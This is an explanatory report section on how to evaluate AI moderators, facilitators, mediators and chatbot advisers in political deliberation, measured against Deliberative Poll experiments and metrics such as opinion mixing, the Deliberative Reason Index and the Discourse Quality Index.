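# Evaluating AI-mediated political deliberation against evidence from deliberative democracy experiments

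## Deliberative polls and the roles AI can play in political discussion

Deliberative democracy is the idea that public decisions should rest on opinions people have formed by weighing reasons together, not just on a count of votes. Since the 1990s, political scientists have tested this idea by bringing ordinary citizens together under favorable conditions and measuring how their knowledge and opinions change. They usually do this with a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lottery, usually to mirror the population, who meet to discuss a public question. In some discussions, software now manages the speaking queue. In others, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes summaries or drafts statements for the group. Some people also discuss political questions alone with a chatbot instead of in a group. Judging whether any of these uses of AI does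 what human deliberation does requires knowing what human deliberation involves.

In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019), James Fishkin, the political scientist behind the most widely studied kind of mini-public, distinguishes deliberative democracy from three more familiar forms. In competitive democracy, parties fight for votes and nobody expects voters to reason their way to a common will. In elite deliberation, representatives weigh the arguments, as James Madison hoped the US Senate would do. Participatory democracy aims to involve as many people as possible, whether or not they have studied the question. In deliberative democracy, ordinary people weigh the arguments themselves, and their views then count equally. Athens had something similar in the fourth century BC, when a proposal from the Assembly became law only if a panel of citizens, drawn by lot, approved it after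 a day of hearing the case for and against.

In this section, deliberation means weighing competing considerations through discussion that meets five conditions, as defined in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005). The discussion must be informed, with arguments supported by reasonably accurate facts, and balanced, with arguments met by contrary arguments. It must be conscientious, meaning that participants talk and listen with civility, and substantive, meaning that they judge arguments on their merits, regardless of who makes them. It must also be comprehensive, giving attention to every view held by a significant part of the population. These conditions are all procedural and do not require participants to be brilliant or to agree at the end.

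### What ordinary polls miss

George Gallup, the pioneer of opinion polling, hoped in the 1930s that newspapers, radio and the sample survey would together recreate the New England town meeting on a national scale. Polling fulfilled half of that hope. A random sample serves political equality by giving every citizen the same chance of selection, but it does not make anyone think about the question, and many respondents answer without much thought. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes". In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about a fictitious Metallic Metals Act, and 70% chose one of the four opinions offered.

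One vote among millions will almost never decide anything, so a busy person has little reason to spend evenings studying pension reform. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance". A conventional poll accurately records the opinions that result, but critics object that people have hardly thought about them.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think under better conditions. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have run more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, typically with a few hundred participants each.

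The organizers first survey a random sample of the population on the issue, then invite the respondents to discuss it. The survey gives them a baseline and lets them check later whether the people who came differ from those who declined. Those who accept receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board with members from the opposing sides usually vets the materials for balance and accuracy.

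The participants then meet, typically for a weekend. The organizers randomly assign them to small groups of about ten to fifteen, so that people talk with strangers unlike themselves. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages the shy, restrains the talkative and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. Between these sessions, all the participants question a panel of experts and policy-makers with competing views. Each group has to agree on what to ask the panel, but it doesn't have to agree on anything else or reach a verdict. At the end, each participant confidentially answers the original survey again.

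The result is two numbers for each question, one from before deliberation and one from after. In South Korea in 2011, for example, the share of participants who supported continued humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% before deliberation to 78% afterwards. Such a change does not by itself show that deliberation caused it, because news during those weeks could also have changed participants' views. Many Deliberative Polls therefore add a control group of comparable people who answer the same surveys without taking part. Suppose that during a heatwave, support for a carbon tax rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 48% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for about 7 of the 15 points.

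That subtraction works only if the two groups were alike at the start, and random assignment is the best way to make them so. When a lottery decides who gets the treatment, the groups differ only by chance. Random sampling, by contrast, allows researchers to generalize from participants to the population. A Deliberative Poll uses random sampling and randomly assigns participants to small groups. But the participants are only those members of the sample who agreed to attend for a weekend, while the control group is usually a second, independent sample. Fishkin and Luskin therefore use the term "(quasi) control groups". They found that people who attended were a little older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stayed away.

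Comparison with a control group also measures only the combined effect of everything in a deliberative poll. That includes what happens before the event, since many people begin to follow the news and talk about the issue at home once they accept the invitation. Fishkin and Luskin listed as open questions how much the moderators, the briefing and the mix of people in each group contribute. Those questions matter much more when engineers propose to replace one part and keep the rest.

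### The trilemma

The reason to replace any part of a Deliberative Poll with AI is scale. Fishkin describes democratic reform as a trilemma among political equality (everyone's view counts the same), mass participation (most of the population takes part) and deliberation (those who take part weigh the arguments). Familiar institutions achieve only two of the three. A referendum offers equality and participation, but most voters have little incentive to study the question. Open meetings and online forums can combine discussion with large numbers, but they draw people with time, organization or strong feelings. A Deliberative Poll achieves equality by choosing participants by lottery and deliberation by bringing them together for a weekend, but nearly everyone else in the population is excluded.

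Leaving most citizens at home does not make a deliberative poll less accurate. As Fishkin points out, the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a few hundred people can represent a large country about as well as a small one. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects, however, that citizens who did not deliberate, and whose opinions have not changed, would have to defer blindly to those who did. Fishkin's long-term answer is Deliberation Day, a plan he drew up with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, under which the whole electorate would meet in small groups before a national election.

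Such a plan runs into a shortage of moderators. Fifty million voters talking in groups of twelve on the same day would need more than four million. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), Alice Siu, a colleague of Fishkin's, says that training even thousands would be too hard, and that the dream is to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) likewise cite the trilemma as their reason for using language models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the tension between scale and quality the central problem that AI-augmented deliberation promises to ease, "with varying degrees of credibility".

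The argument from scale holds only if automated discussions are still deliberative and still treat people equally. Otherwise, automation lets millions of people take part without resolving the trilemma.

### Four roles for AI

Systems described as AI-mediated deliberation differ so much that a finding about one may not apply to another. They are easiest to distinguish by the part of the Deliberative Poll each one takes over.

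Of the roles AI can play in a discussion, the automated moderator takes over the least. It runs the agenda, the speaking queue and the time limits, and generates little or no language. On Stanford's video platform, participants press a button to join the queue and speak for up to 45 seconds. The software prompts people who have been silent and asks the group whether it wants to move on. It also transcribes the talk and scores it for offensive language. When the score passes a threshold, the platform asks the other participants to judge the remark, and if a majority finds it offensive, it cuts the speaker off for a few minutes. Ashish Goel, one of the project's leaders, acknowledged to Stanford HAI that the software is poor at reading body language and sensing undercurrents in a room, which a human moderator can do. The rest of the Deliberative Poll can stay the same, including the random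 sample, the briefing, the fellow citizens and the experts. Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* lists projects of this kind in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States.

An AI facilitator is a large language model that sends messages into a live human discussion to summarize, prompt or question. It also replaces the moderator, but it adds its own words to the discussion, and its summaries have to leave something out. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which groups of three divided real donation money among charities after five minutes of text chat. In the larger study, with 675 people, each group went through three rounds in random order: one with a facilitator that mainly summarized, one with a facilitator that followed a list of common discussion failures and remedies, and one with no facilitator.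 Because every group also worked without the AI, the researchers could estimate its effect. Citizens still talk to each other in this design, but they don't have the weeks of preparation or the expert panel of a Deliberative Poll. Groups that agreed more also had more say over where the money went, which creates a pressure to agree that a Deliberative Poll tries to avoid.

An AI mediator is a language-model system that collects people's written opinions and drafts statements the group may endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, whose users write an opinion, rank the drafts, criticize the winner and rank the revisions. Participants send text to the system and read its synthesis, and they do not have to answer one another. Tessler and colleagues place gathering opinions and managing live talk outside the mediator's role and suggest that human moderators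 or other software could handle them, so a mediator could in principle be part of a larger event with briefings and experts. It would still add a joint text for the group to approve, which a Deliberative Poll deliberately omits.

An AI adviser is a chatbot that discusses a political question with one person at a time, without other citizens. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans online and had most of them discuss policy proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls with one of six leading models. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The study kept only the proposals and the before-and-after surveys from the original procedure. The model replaced the briefing, the moderator, the experts and the other participants, and no advisory board reviewed its responses in advance.

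Whether a conversation with an adviser can count as deliberation depends on the definition. In a 2005 footnote, Fishkin and Luskin did not rule out that a person might deliberate alone, particularly if new technologies came to substitute for dialogue with others. They required real interpersonal exchange for the time being, because they knew of no other way to meet their five conditions to a significant degree. A chatbot might well meet the first two if it is accurate and presents both sides. It is harder to see how it would meet the last, since the person talks to nobody who actually holds the opposing view.

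### Same opinions, different routes

AI might reproduce the measured benefits of human deliberation, or it might produce agreement and opinion change by other means, and similar survey results cannot show which. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a chatbot may shift opinion in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll but through a different mechanism. Writing about the same project in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. Steering is a shift in people's conclusions that comes from the AI system rather than from the participants' own exchange. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that facilitators moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points without significantly increasing agreement.

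As a control, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned a quarter of their participants to chat with the model about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned chatbots, so using one might in itself have changed participants' views on those topics. The travel group allows the researchers to separate that effect from the effect of discussing the policy. The study cannot compare a chatbot with a Deliberative Poll on equal terms, however, because people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with other participants, which may account for part of any difference.

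Convergence and homogenization can look identical in a survey. Convergence is a fall in the spread of opinions, whatever its cause. Homogenization is a loss of variety in opinions, arguments or wording that the reasons exchanged do not explain. For example, five neighbors might rate a proposed bus lane at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, then at 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 after an hour's discussion, so that the standard deviation drops from 2.8 to 0.9. Perhaps the two opponents learned that the parking spaces would stay, and the two enthusiasts learned that the lane would save only three minutes. If each neighbor can still give a different reason for their rating, the group has converged without homogenizing. The same ratings could also result from an AI facilitator repeatedly describing the group as leaning towards a balanced compromise. If nobody heard a new fact and all five now explain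 themselves in the facilitator's phrase, the group has also homogenized.

Homogenization can also happen without convergence, if the neighbors stay at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 but all come to argue from the same three points that a chatbot supplied. Human groups can also homogenize without AI, through conformity and the wish to avoid a quarrel. Fishkin and Luskin report that the spread of opinion within their small groups sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and suggest that moderators who enforce balance may be one reason it did not always shrink. To judge whether a narrower spread after an AI-run discussion is a success or a warning sign, evaluators therefore need to examine the reasons people gave and what a comparable group did without the AI.

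## How opinion change and discussion quality are measured

Researchers can summarize the before-and-after answers from a Deliberative Poll in several ways, each of which leaves something out. Many researchers also test what participants know, and some score transcripts of the discussions.

### Shifts, spreads and gaps

The simplest summary is the mean shift net of control, the same subtraction as in the carbon-tax example earlier, applied to average answers:

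net shift = (participants' mean after − participants' mean before) − (control mean after − control mean before)

Opposite movements cancel out in the net shift in opinion. If half the participants go up by three points and the other half go down by three, the result is zero, the same as if nobody had changed their opinion.

To find out whether people moved closer together, researchers use the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. The sample variance adds up the squared distances of the n answers from their mean and divides by n − 1:

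s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ÷ (n − 1)

(The earlier bus-lane example divided by n, which is right for a complete group of five. Survey researchers divide by n − 1 because their respondents stand for a larger population.) *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage change in variance for each question, so −20% means a fifth less disagreement. It also finds that people who merely answer the same survey twice tend to move closer together, so a control group is as necessary for interpreting a fall in variance as for interpreting a shift in the mean. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder measure of spread for groups of three, the distance between the two most extreme opinions. In a group of fifteen, this measure would depend too much on two people who refused to change their opinions.

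The partisan gap is the distance between the average positions of two parties' supporters. Researchers measure how much it changes from before deliberation to after, then subtract the change in the control group. It is the natural measure of polarization between parties, but it doesn't capture disagreement within each party, which can grow even as the averages move closer together.

### Who changed places with whom

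Suppose five people rate a proposal at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The two who rate it lowest support one party, the two who rate it highest support the other, and the person in the middle supports neither. The table compares two ways their discussion might end, with the five people listed in the same order each time.

| | Before: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | After, in parallel: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | After, reshuffled: 5, 3, 7, 4, 6 |
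|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sample variance | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Partisan gap | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Stance softening | – | 1 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau | – | 1 | 0.2 |

Both endings have the same mean and variance. In the parallel ending, everyone has moved halfway to the middle and their order is unchanged. In the reshuffled ending, the person who began at 1 now likes the proposal more than the person who began at 7.

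Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, captures that difference. Take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterwards:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In the parallel ending, all ten pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. In the reshuffled ending, six keep their order and four reverse, so tau is (6 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.2. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing, and a lower tau means more mixing. Real surveys contain many ties, so Goyal and colleagues break them by adding a tiny random number to each person's answers, using the same number for that person before and after.

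Goyal and colleagues introduced the measure because conformity and reconsideration can produce the same fall in variance. If people drift towards the group's average out of politeness, or because their extreme first answers were partly accidental, they should mostly keep their order of opinion. If they weigh the arguments, the same argument will convince some and not others, so their order will change. Likewise, variance rises both when everyone hardens the view they came with, as in an echo chamber, and when supporters and skeptics trade places at the extremes.

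Stance softening measures whether people with extreme views moved towards the middle. It is the correlation between people's first answers and how those answers later changed, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means high answers tended to fall and low answers to rise. Because it is a correlation, it does not show how far people moved. If five people started at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and their answers moved only a hundredth of the way to the middle, softening would be 1. It would also be 1 if they swapped sides and ended at 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, although nobody would be more moderate.

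Careless answering distorts both measures. Someone who ticks boxes at random in the second survey changes rank without any thought, which lowers tau. Someone who ticked 10 by accident in the first survey can only move down, which looks like softening. Goyal and colleagues calculate that if everyone answered both surveys at random, softening would be about 0.71 and tau would be close to zero. Ordinary respondents are more careful than that, but still far from consistent. In the control group of a 2022 forum run with Meta, the median tau was only about 0.3. The useful figure is therefore the difference from the control group. This comparison still assumes that both groups answer with equal care, but people who have just spent hours on a topic may fill in the second survey more carefully than the control group, or less carefully because they are tired.

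In an event with many small groups, a low tau can also result from people conforming to their own groups, because Goyal and colleagues calculate it across all participants together. For example, the members of one group might start at 1, 2 and 9 and move to 3, 4 and 5, while those of another start at 3, 8 and 10 and move to 6, 7 and 8. The order within each group stays the same, but the person who started at 9 now ranks below two people in the other group who started lower, and tau for all six is 0.73. Calculating tau within each group as well would help to detect this.

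A high tau does not prove conformity either. If an expert reveals that a bridge will cost half of what everyone believed, and all the participants raise their support by two points, tau stays at 1 even though they had good reason to change their minds. The measure also leaves out people who formed an opinion only during the event, since they have no earlier rank to compare. In the 2022 forum, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% of participants' answers.

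### Knowledge and shared reasoning

A factual knowledge index is the share of factual questions that a person answers correctly, such as which level of government pays for a program. The gain is the change in this share from before to after deliberation, minus the control group's change over the same period. Subtracting the control group's change accounts for what people learn from the news or from having seen the questions before. With four options per question, guessing yields 25% on average. The index depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose. If they take them all from the briefing, it mostly measures whether people read the briefing. It also does not measure whether anyone used the facts in forming an opinion.

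Asking people how well they understand a policy measures their confidence rather than their understanding. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who spent seven minutes writing down what they knew, did not know and were assuming rated their own understanding lower than people who had watched an unrelated video, even though the exercise had not reduced their knowledge.

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is meant to measure whether a group has come to share a way of reasoning about an issue. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, start from the idea that people who deliberate well need not agree on what to do, but should agree on which considerations matter and what follows from them. Two people who differ sharply about the risks of nuclear power should then differ about as much on whether to build reactors. A typical survey has 20 to 40 statements about the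 issue, and participants also rank a few policy options. In a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, participants sorted statements such as one claiming that sealing the road would benefit the environment.

For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their answers to the statements are, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. They do the same for the pair's policy rankings and take the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign. In the form given by Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the group's score is:

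DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Take three jurors, Ana, Ben and Carla:

| Pair | Similarity on considerations | Similarity on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the DRI is 0.6. Ana and Carla disagree about the policies but hardly lower the score, because their disagreement matches how differently they view the issue. Ben and Carla lower it a lot, because they favor similar policies but their considerations have almost nothing in common, so their agreement has no visible basis in shared reasons. In *Deliberative Reason Index*, a chapter on the method, Niemeyer and Veri treat the score as a property of the whole group, and none of the three jurors could have a DRI alone.

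Veri (2026) emphasizes in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* that the index involves no judgment about which opinions are true. This makes it usable on questions without a right answer, but a group whose members share a false belief about erosion could score as well as a group that had read the geological evidence.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that pressure to conform should not raise the DRI. This holds if people conform on policy but keep their own considerations, because the gaps then widen. But if a persuasive speaker or chatbot brings everyone to the same considerations and the same policies, every correlation is 1, every gap is zero, and the DRI is a perfect 1. A homogenized group would therefore score as ideal. To address this, Flechtner adds a measure of diversity, which is the average distance between all pairs of participants, based on their complete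 sets of answers. A high DRI is a greater achievement for a group that started far apart than for a group of near-identical people.

Current evidence is against using simulated citizens to estimate the DRI. Veri reports a comparison of 60 language models with 190 citizens from nine deliberative events that had measurably improved group reasoning. Only four models reproduced the citizens' patterns in more than 60% of tests.

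### Scoring what people say

The measures described so far come from surveys. The standard measure of the discussion itself is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for coding parliamentary speeches. It draws on Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue if they want to persuade by reasons alone. Coders score each relevant contribution on several dimensions. Li and colleagues adapted the index to online chat, replacing the original dimension of open participation with engagement. The table shows the two ends of each of their scales and, in the last column, how closely a language model's scores matched those of human raters on 89 messages.

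| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score | Correlation, model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it or builds on it | 0.57 |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete justifications | 0.74 |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good | 0.31 |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative remarks about the people affected | 2: at least one positive remark | 0.05 |
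| Respect for demands | 0: only negative remarks about others' proposals | 2: at least one positive remark | 0.61 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them | 0.49 |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: seeks common ground on the policy at hand | 0.63 |
| Total | | | 0.70 |

A message like "I'm against it" earns very few points, but one participant's message in Li and colleagues' study earns points on several dimensions. The participant acknowledged that live facial recognition has advantages, objected that it is too broad, and proposed searches with a warrant after a crime instead.

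*AQuA* (2024) presents an automated score that combines 20 indices of discussion quality for each post. The weight of each index depends on how closely experts' coding of it matches non-experts' judgments of whether a comment is deliberative. A single score makes comparison easier, but someone still has to decide how much politeness should count relative to good reasons.

The DQI measures how speakers argue, so a speaker who clearly links a false premise to a conclusion can get full marks. A high score also does not mean that anyone was listening, and Niemeyer and colleagues object that adding up individual contributions misses what happens between people. Flechtner ran 1,980 simulated discussions among groups made up entirely of language models, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, and found that the models' talk matched human deliberation on procedural quality while their DRI rose only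 slightly. Good scores for talk can therefore occur without much gain in shared reasoning, but because the groups had no human members, the result does not show that people who deliberate with AI reason poorly.

Critics have also long complained that the DQI favors people who argue like lawyers. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) therefore score emotion and storytelling alongside rationality and civility in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* In German comments about climate change on X, public speakers were more rational and civil, while other users engaged more with each other and showed more humor, negative emotion and incivility. The comparison between the two groups therefore depends on which of these qualities the index counts.

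These scores don't measure how evenly people spoke, so researchers also compare each person's share of the words or speaking time. They often summarize these shares with the Gini coefficient, which is also used to measure income inequality. It adds up the differences between all pairs of people and scales the result so that 0 means equal shares. If five people speak for ten minutes each, it is 0. If they speak for 30, 10, 5, 5 and 0 minutes, it is 0.52, and if one person does all the talking it is 0.8, the maximum for a group of five. Researchers can also check whether groups such as women or people without a degree speak less than their numbers would suggest. However, people who speak for the same amount of time don't necessarily have the same influence, and some people prefer to listen. In an American student-organized event on Stanford's platform, Goyal and colleagues found that an average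 of 28% of participants said nothing on a given agenda item.

Unequal participation can also affect the quality score. Li and colleagues' main measure averages over messages, so members who send more messages count more. By that measure, groups whose members had first reflected with a chatbot scored significantly higher than groups whose members had reflected alone (p = 0.026 before correction for multiple tests). When every member counted equally, the difference was almost as large but just missed significance (p = 0.054).

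### Language models as judges

Coding transcripts by hand is slow and trained coders disagree, so researchers now mostly use language models. In an early test, *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with eight research assistants on 30 statements from video discussions. Each rated whether a statement offered supporting examples, introduced new ideas, built on earlier statements and was likely to improve the discussion that followed. The assistants agreed with one another only weakly to moderately. GPT-4's ratings were usually closer than a single assistant's to the average of the other assistants' ratings. Pairs of assistants did better than GPT-4 only on supporting examples, while groups of three did better on all four criteria.

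GPT-4 also scored statements lower than the humans did on some criteria and higher on others. On a five-point scale, its scores were 0.64 lower for supporting examples and 0.31 higher for improving the discussion. Such a bias has little effect on a comparison between two groups, provided it is equally large in both.

Two scores with the same name may measure different things. Gelauff and colleagues' first criterion, "justification", rewards examples and anecdotes. On the DQI scale that Li and colleagues use, a mere illustration counts as inferior justification and earns one point out of three. The same story could therefore score well on one scale and poorly on the other, even if both judges applied their scales correctly.

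Later studies tested more models on more text. Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, had models from OpenAI and Google code parliamentary debates with the DQI and found them about as reliable as human annotators. Their accuracy improved with more coded examples in the prompt, leveling off at 25 to 50. *Can We Use Automated Approaches to Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?* (2025) compared methods on 3,862 hand-coded comments on news videos. Newer methods, including GPT-4o, generally beat word lists and older classifiers, but similar models performed very differently. The size of the advantage also depended strongly on the concept, so a model that detects incivility well may still judge rationality poorly.

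Frey and colleagues compared several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and applied the one that best balanced accuracy, size and speed to 64,223 comments. They conclude that such models can reliably recognize even storytelling and emotion, which writers often only hint at. These features are also rare, so raw accuracy is misleading. If 2% of comments contain a story, a model that never finds one would be 98% accurate.

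The same difficulty appears in Li and colleagues' validation. Their judge was Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, which scored all 10,486 messages three times. Its group averages barely changed from run to run (a correlation of 0.95), but a judge can be consistently wrong, so three human raters also scored each of 108 messages. The model and the human majority agreed 93.5% of the time on whether a message was relevant at all. Their scores had a respectable correlation of 0.70 for the total score on relevant messages, but only 0.05 for respect for groups, even though the two gave the same score on that dimension to 73% of messages. The correlation can be this low because nearly every message gets the neutral score for respect for groups, which leaves hardly any variation. If an experiment relied on this judge to report an improvement in respect for groups, the result would deserve little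 trust.

### When the judge has shaped the discussion

In the same experiment, Gemma 4 was also the chatbot that a third of the participants used to reflect before meeting their groups, so it judged conversations that it had helped some participants prepare for.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored only 0.23 points higher in total than groups that had watched the video, and the model's scores were within one point of the human raters' on only 48% of messages. Random errors largely cancel out over the about 27 messages in an average group, but a consistent bias of a quarter of a point in favor of the chatbot groups would be enough to create the whole effect.

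Such a bias could arise in two ways. First, the chatbot was instructed to help people understand opposing views, and the scoring scheme gives up to three points for acknowledging counterarguments, so the chatbot may have prepared people to do what the scheme rewards. That is not the whole explanation, because people who reflected alone answered much the same questions and their groups scored no higher than the control groups. Second, participants may have picked up the chatbot's phrasing, and Gemma may rate such phrasing highly. Participants wrote every message in the discussions themselves, which limits this second risk but does not remove it.

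To check Gemma's scores, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore every message, and the two models' group averages correlated at 0.88. But both are Google models and may share biases. Flechtner cites research on a "shared illusion", in which model judges' scores agree because they reflect the same surface features rather than the substance.

A better test is to have human raters score only a sample of the messages, without knowing which condition each came from, and check whether the model's error (its score minus theirs) is the same in each condition. Li and colleagues' validation sample includes 36 messages from each of their three conditions, but they report agreement only for all the messages together. Even separate results for each condition would be based on too few messages to rule out a bias of a quarter of a point.

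The problem is more serious when an AI facilitator contributes to the discussion. Its fluent summaries would raise the group's average score unless researchers score only the human messages. Even then, a participant who repeats the facilitator's compromise can earn the same two points for constructive politics as one who worked out a compromise unaided.

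## What experiments on human deliberation have found

The best-known measurements of how deliberation changes a divided public come from America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primary season. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 526 registered voters who spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited them as a stratified random sample of the country and also recruited a control group of 844 voters. The participants talked in groups of about 13, which kept the same members all weekend.

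### The partisan gap in Dallas

Participants and controls rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. In each party, most supporters who took a position also had to be on the same side as the party's most extreme members.

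By the researchers' count, the two parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, whose opinions barely moved. One of those 20 was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, on which the gap did not shrink significantly but Republicans crossed over to join Democrats in favor. Based on the published averages, the mean partisan gap across all 26 proposals fell by nearly a quarter, from about 3.9 points to 3.0.

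On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' average support moved in the same direction, and the gap usually shrank because one party moved further than the other. Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.1 to 4.7, while support among Democrats, who already opposed the idea, fell from 3.3 to 2.4. Average support for giving every newborn child a government-funded savings bond fell from 6.8 to 3.5 among Democrats and from 2.7 to 1.4 among Republicans. This pattern looks more like arguments persuading people in both parties than like the parties compromising out of politeness.

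A slanted briefing could also move both parties the same way, if the usual vetting had failed. But participants moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the economy. A consistent political slant would not easily produce that combination, although a different slant on each topic could.

Careless first answers are unlikely to explain the narrowing either. On all 26 proposals, people who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle significantly more than their counterparts in the control group. But deliberation evidently does not bring parties together on every subject, since the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals.

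The participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings changed by less than one degree. The people who had given the most extreme answers on policy warmed most to the other party, perhaps because they had had the least serious contact with it before.

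### One year later

Most of these changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July and October 2020 and after that year's presidential election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after Dallas, participants' scores had moved a long way back towards where they began, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear in comparison with the control group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had faded similarly.

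Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversal does not matter if the purpose is to advise a government, because a Deliberative Poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. The participants had also gone home to a bitter election campaign. But the reversal does matter to anyone who hopes that a weekend of discussion, or a conversation with a chatbot, will leave the public permanently less divided.

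A year later, however, the two groups' voting intentions differed widely. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely, felt more strongly that their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about politics in general. In their statistical models, these three changes made people more likely to vote, and the leftward shift during the weekend made them more likely to vote for Biden.

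That explains only a small part of the difference. About 12 voters in every 100 would have to switch from Trump to Biden to turn a 3.8-point lead into a 28.2-point lead. In the models, the weekend's opinion changes account for an increase of only about 2 percentage points in the probability of voting for Biden, or about 6 points among people whose initial scores were between 3 and 5.

Some of the difference may have existed before anyone went to Dallas. The 2021 tables on party feelings cover 178 Democratic participants and only 120 Republicans, so the raw lead depends partly on who came. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by training a model on the control group to predict people's votes from their earlier characteristics, including party and opinions of both candidates, and then applying it to the participants. The model predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated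 support for Biden among those in the middle. They also found no sign that selective dropout from the later surveys, or a different view of the government's response to the pandemic, had caused the gap.

America in One Room did not randomly assign people to deliberate. Grönlund and Herne, in *Experimental Methods*, recommend drawing lots among people who have already agreed to take part or, better still, among those who show up. Without such a draw, participants may differ from the control group in ways that no statistical adjustment can correct. This weakness affects the vote result more than the weekend results, since a year leaves much more time for such differences to matter.

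### Is it the briefing or the discussion?

A chatbot that explains the issues might do nearly as well as a group of citizens if people change their minds mainly because they read a good briefing. But if they change their minds because they have to talk with one another, replacing the other citizens with a chatbot would remove the most important part of deliberation.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) describes an experiment that separated the effect of discussion from the effects of the invitation, the reading and the anticipation. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built it into a Deliberative Poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed a plan to expand the airport, which was already a prominent local issue, and the sharing of revenue between towns, which was not. Half discussed the airport first and half revenue sharing. Midway through, each half had formally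 discussed one issue but not the other, so the researchers could compare the two halves on each issue. The sample is weaker than the design, because only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*.

In a nationwide experiment in Tanzania on how to use the country's natural gas, some people received information without deliberating. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) found in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* that deliberation changed opinions, while information alone had no significant effect. The effects did not spread to people in the same communities who had not taken part. Fishkin and colleagues conclude from the New Haven and Tanzanian experiments that people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

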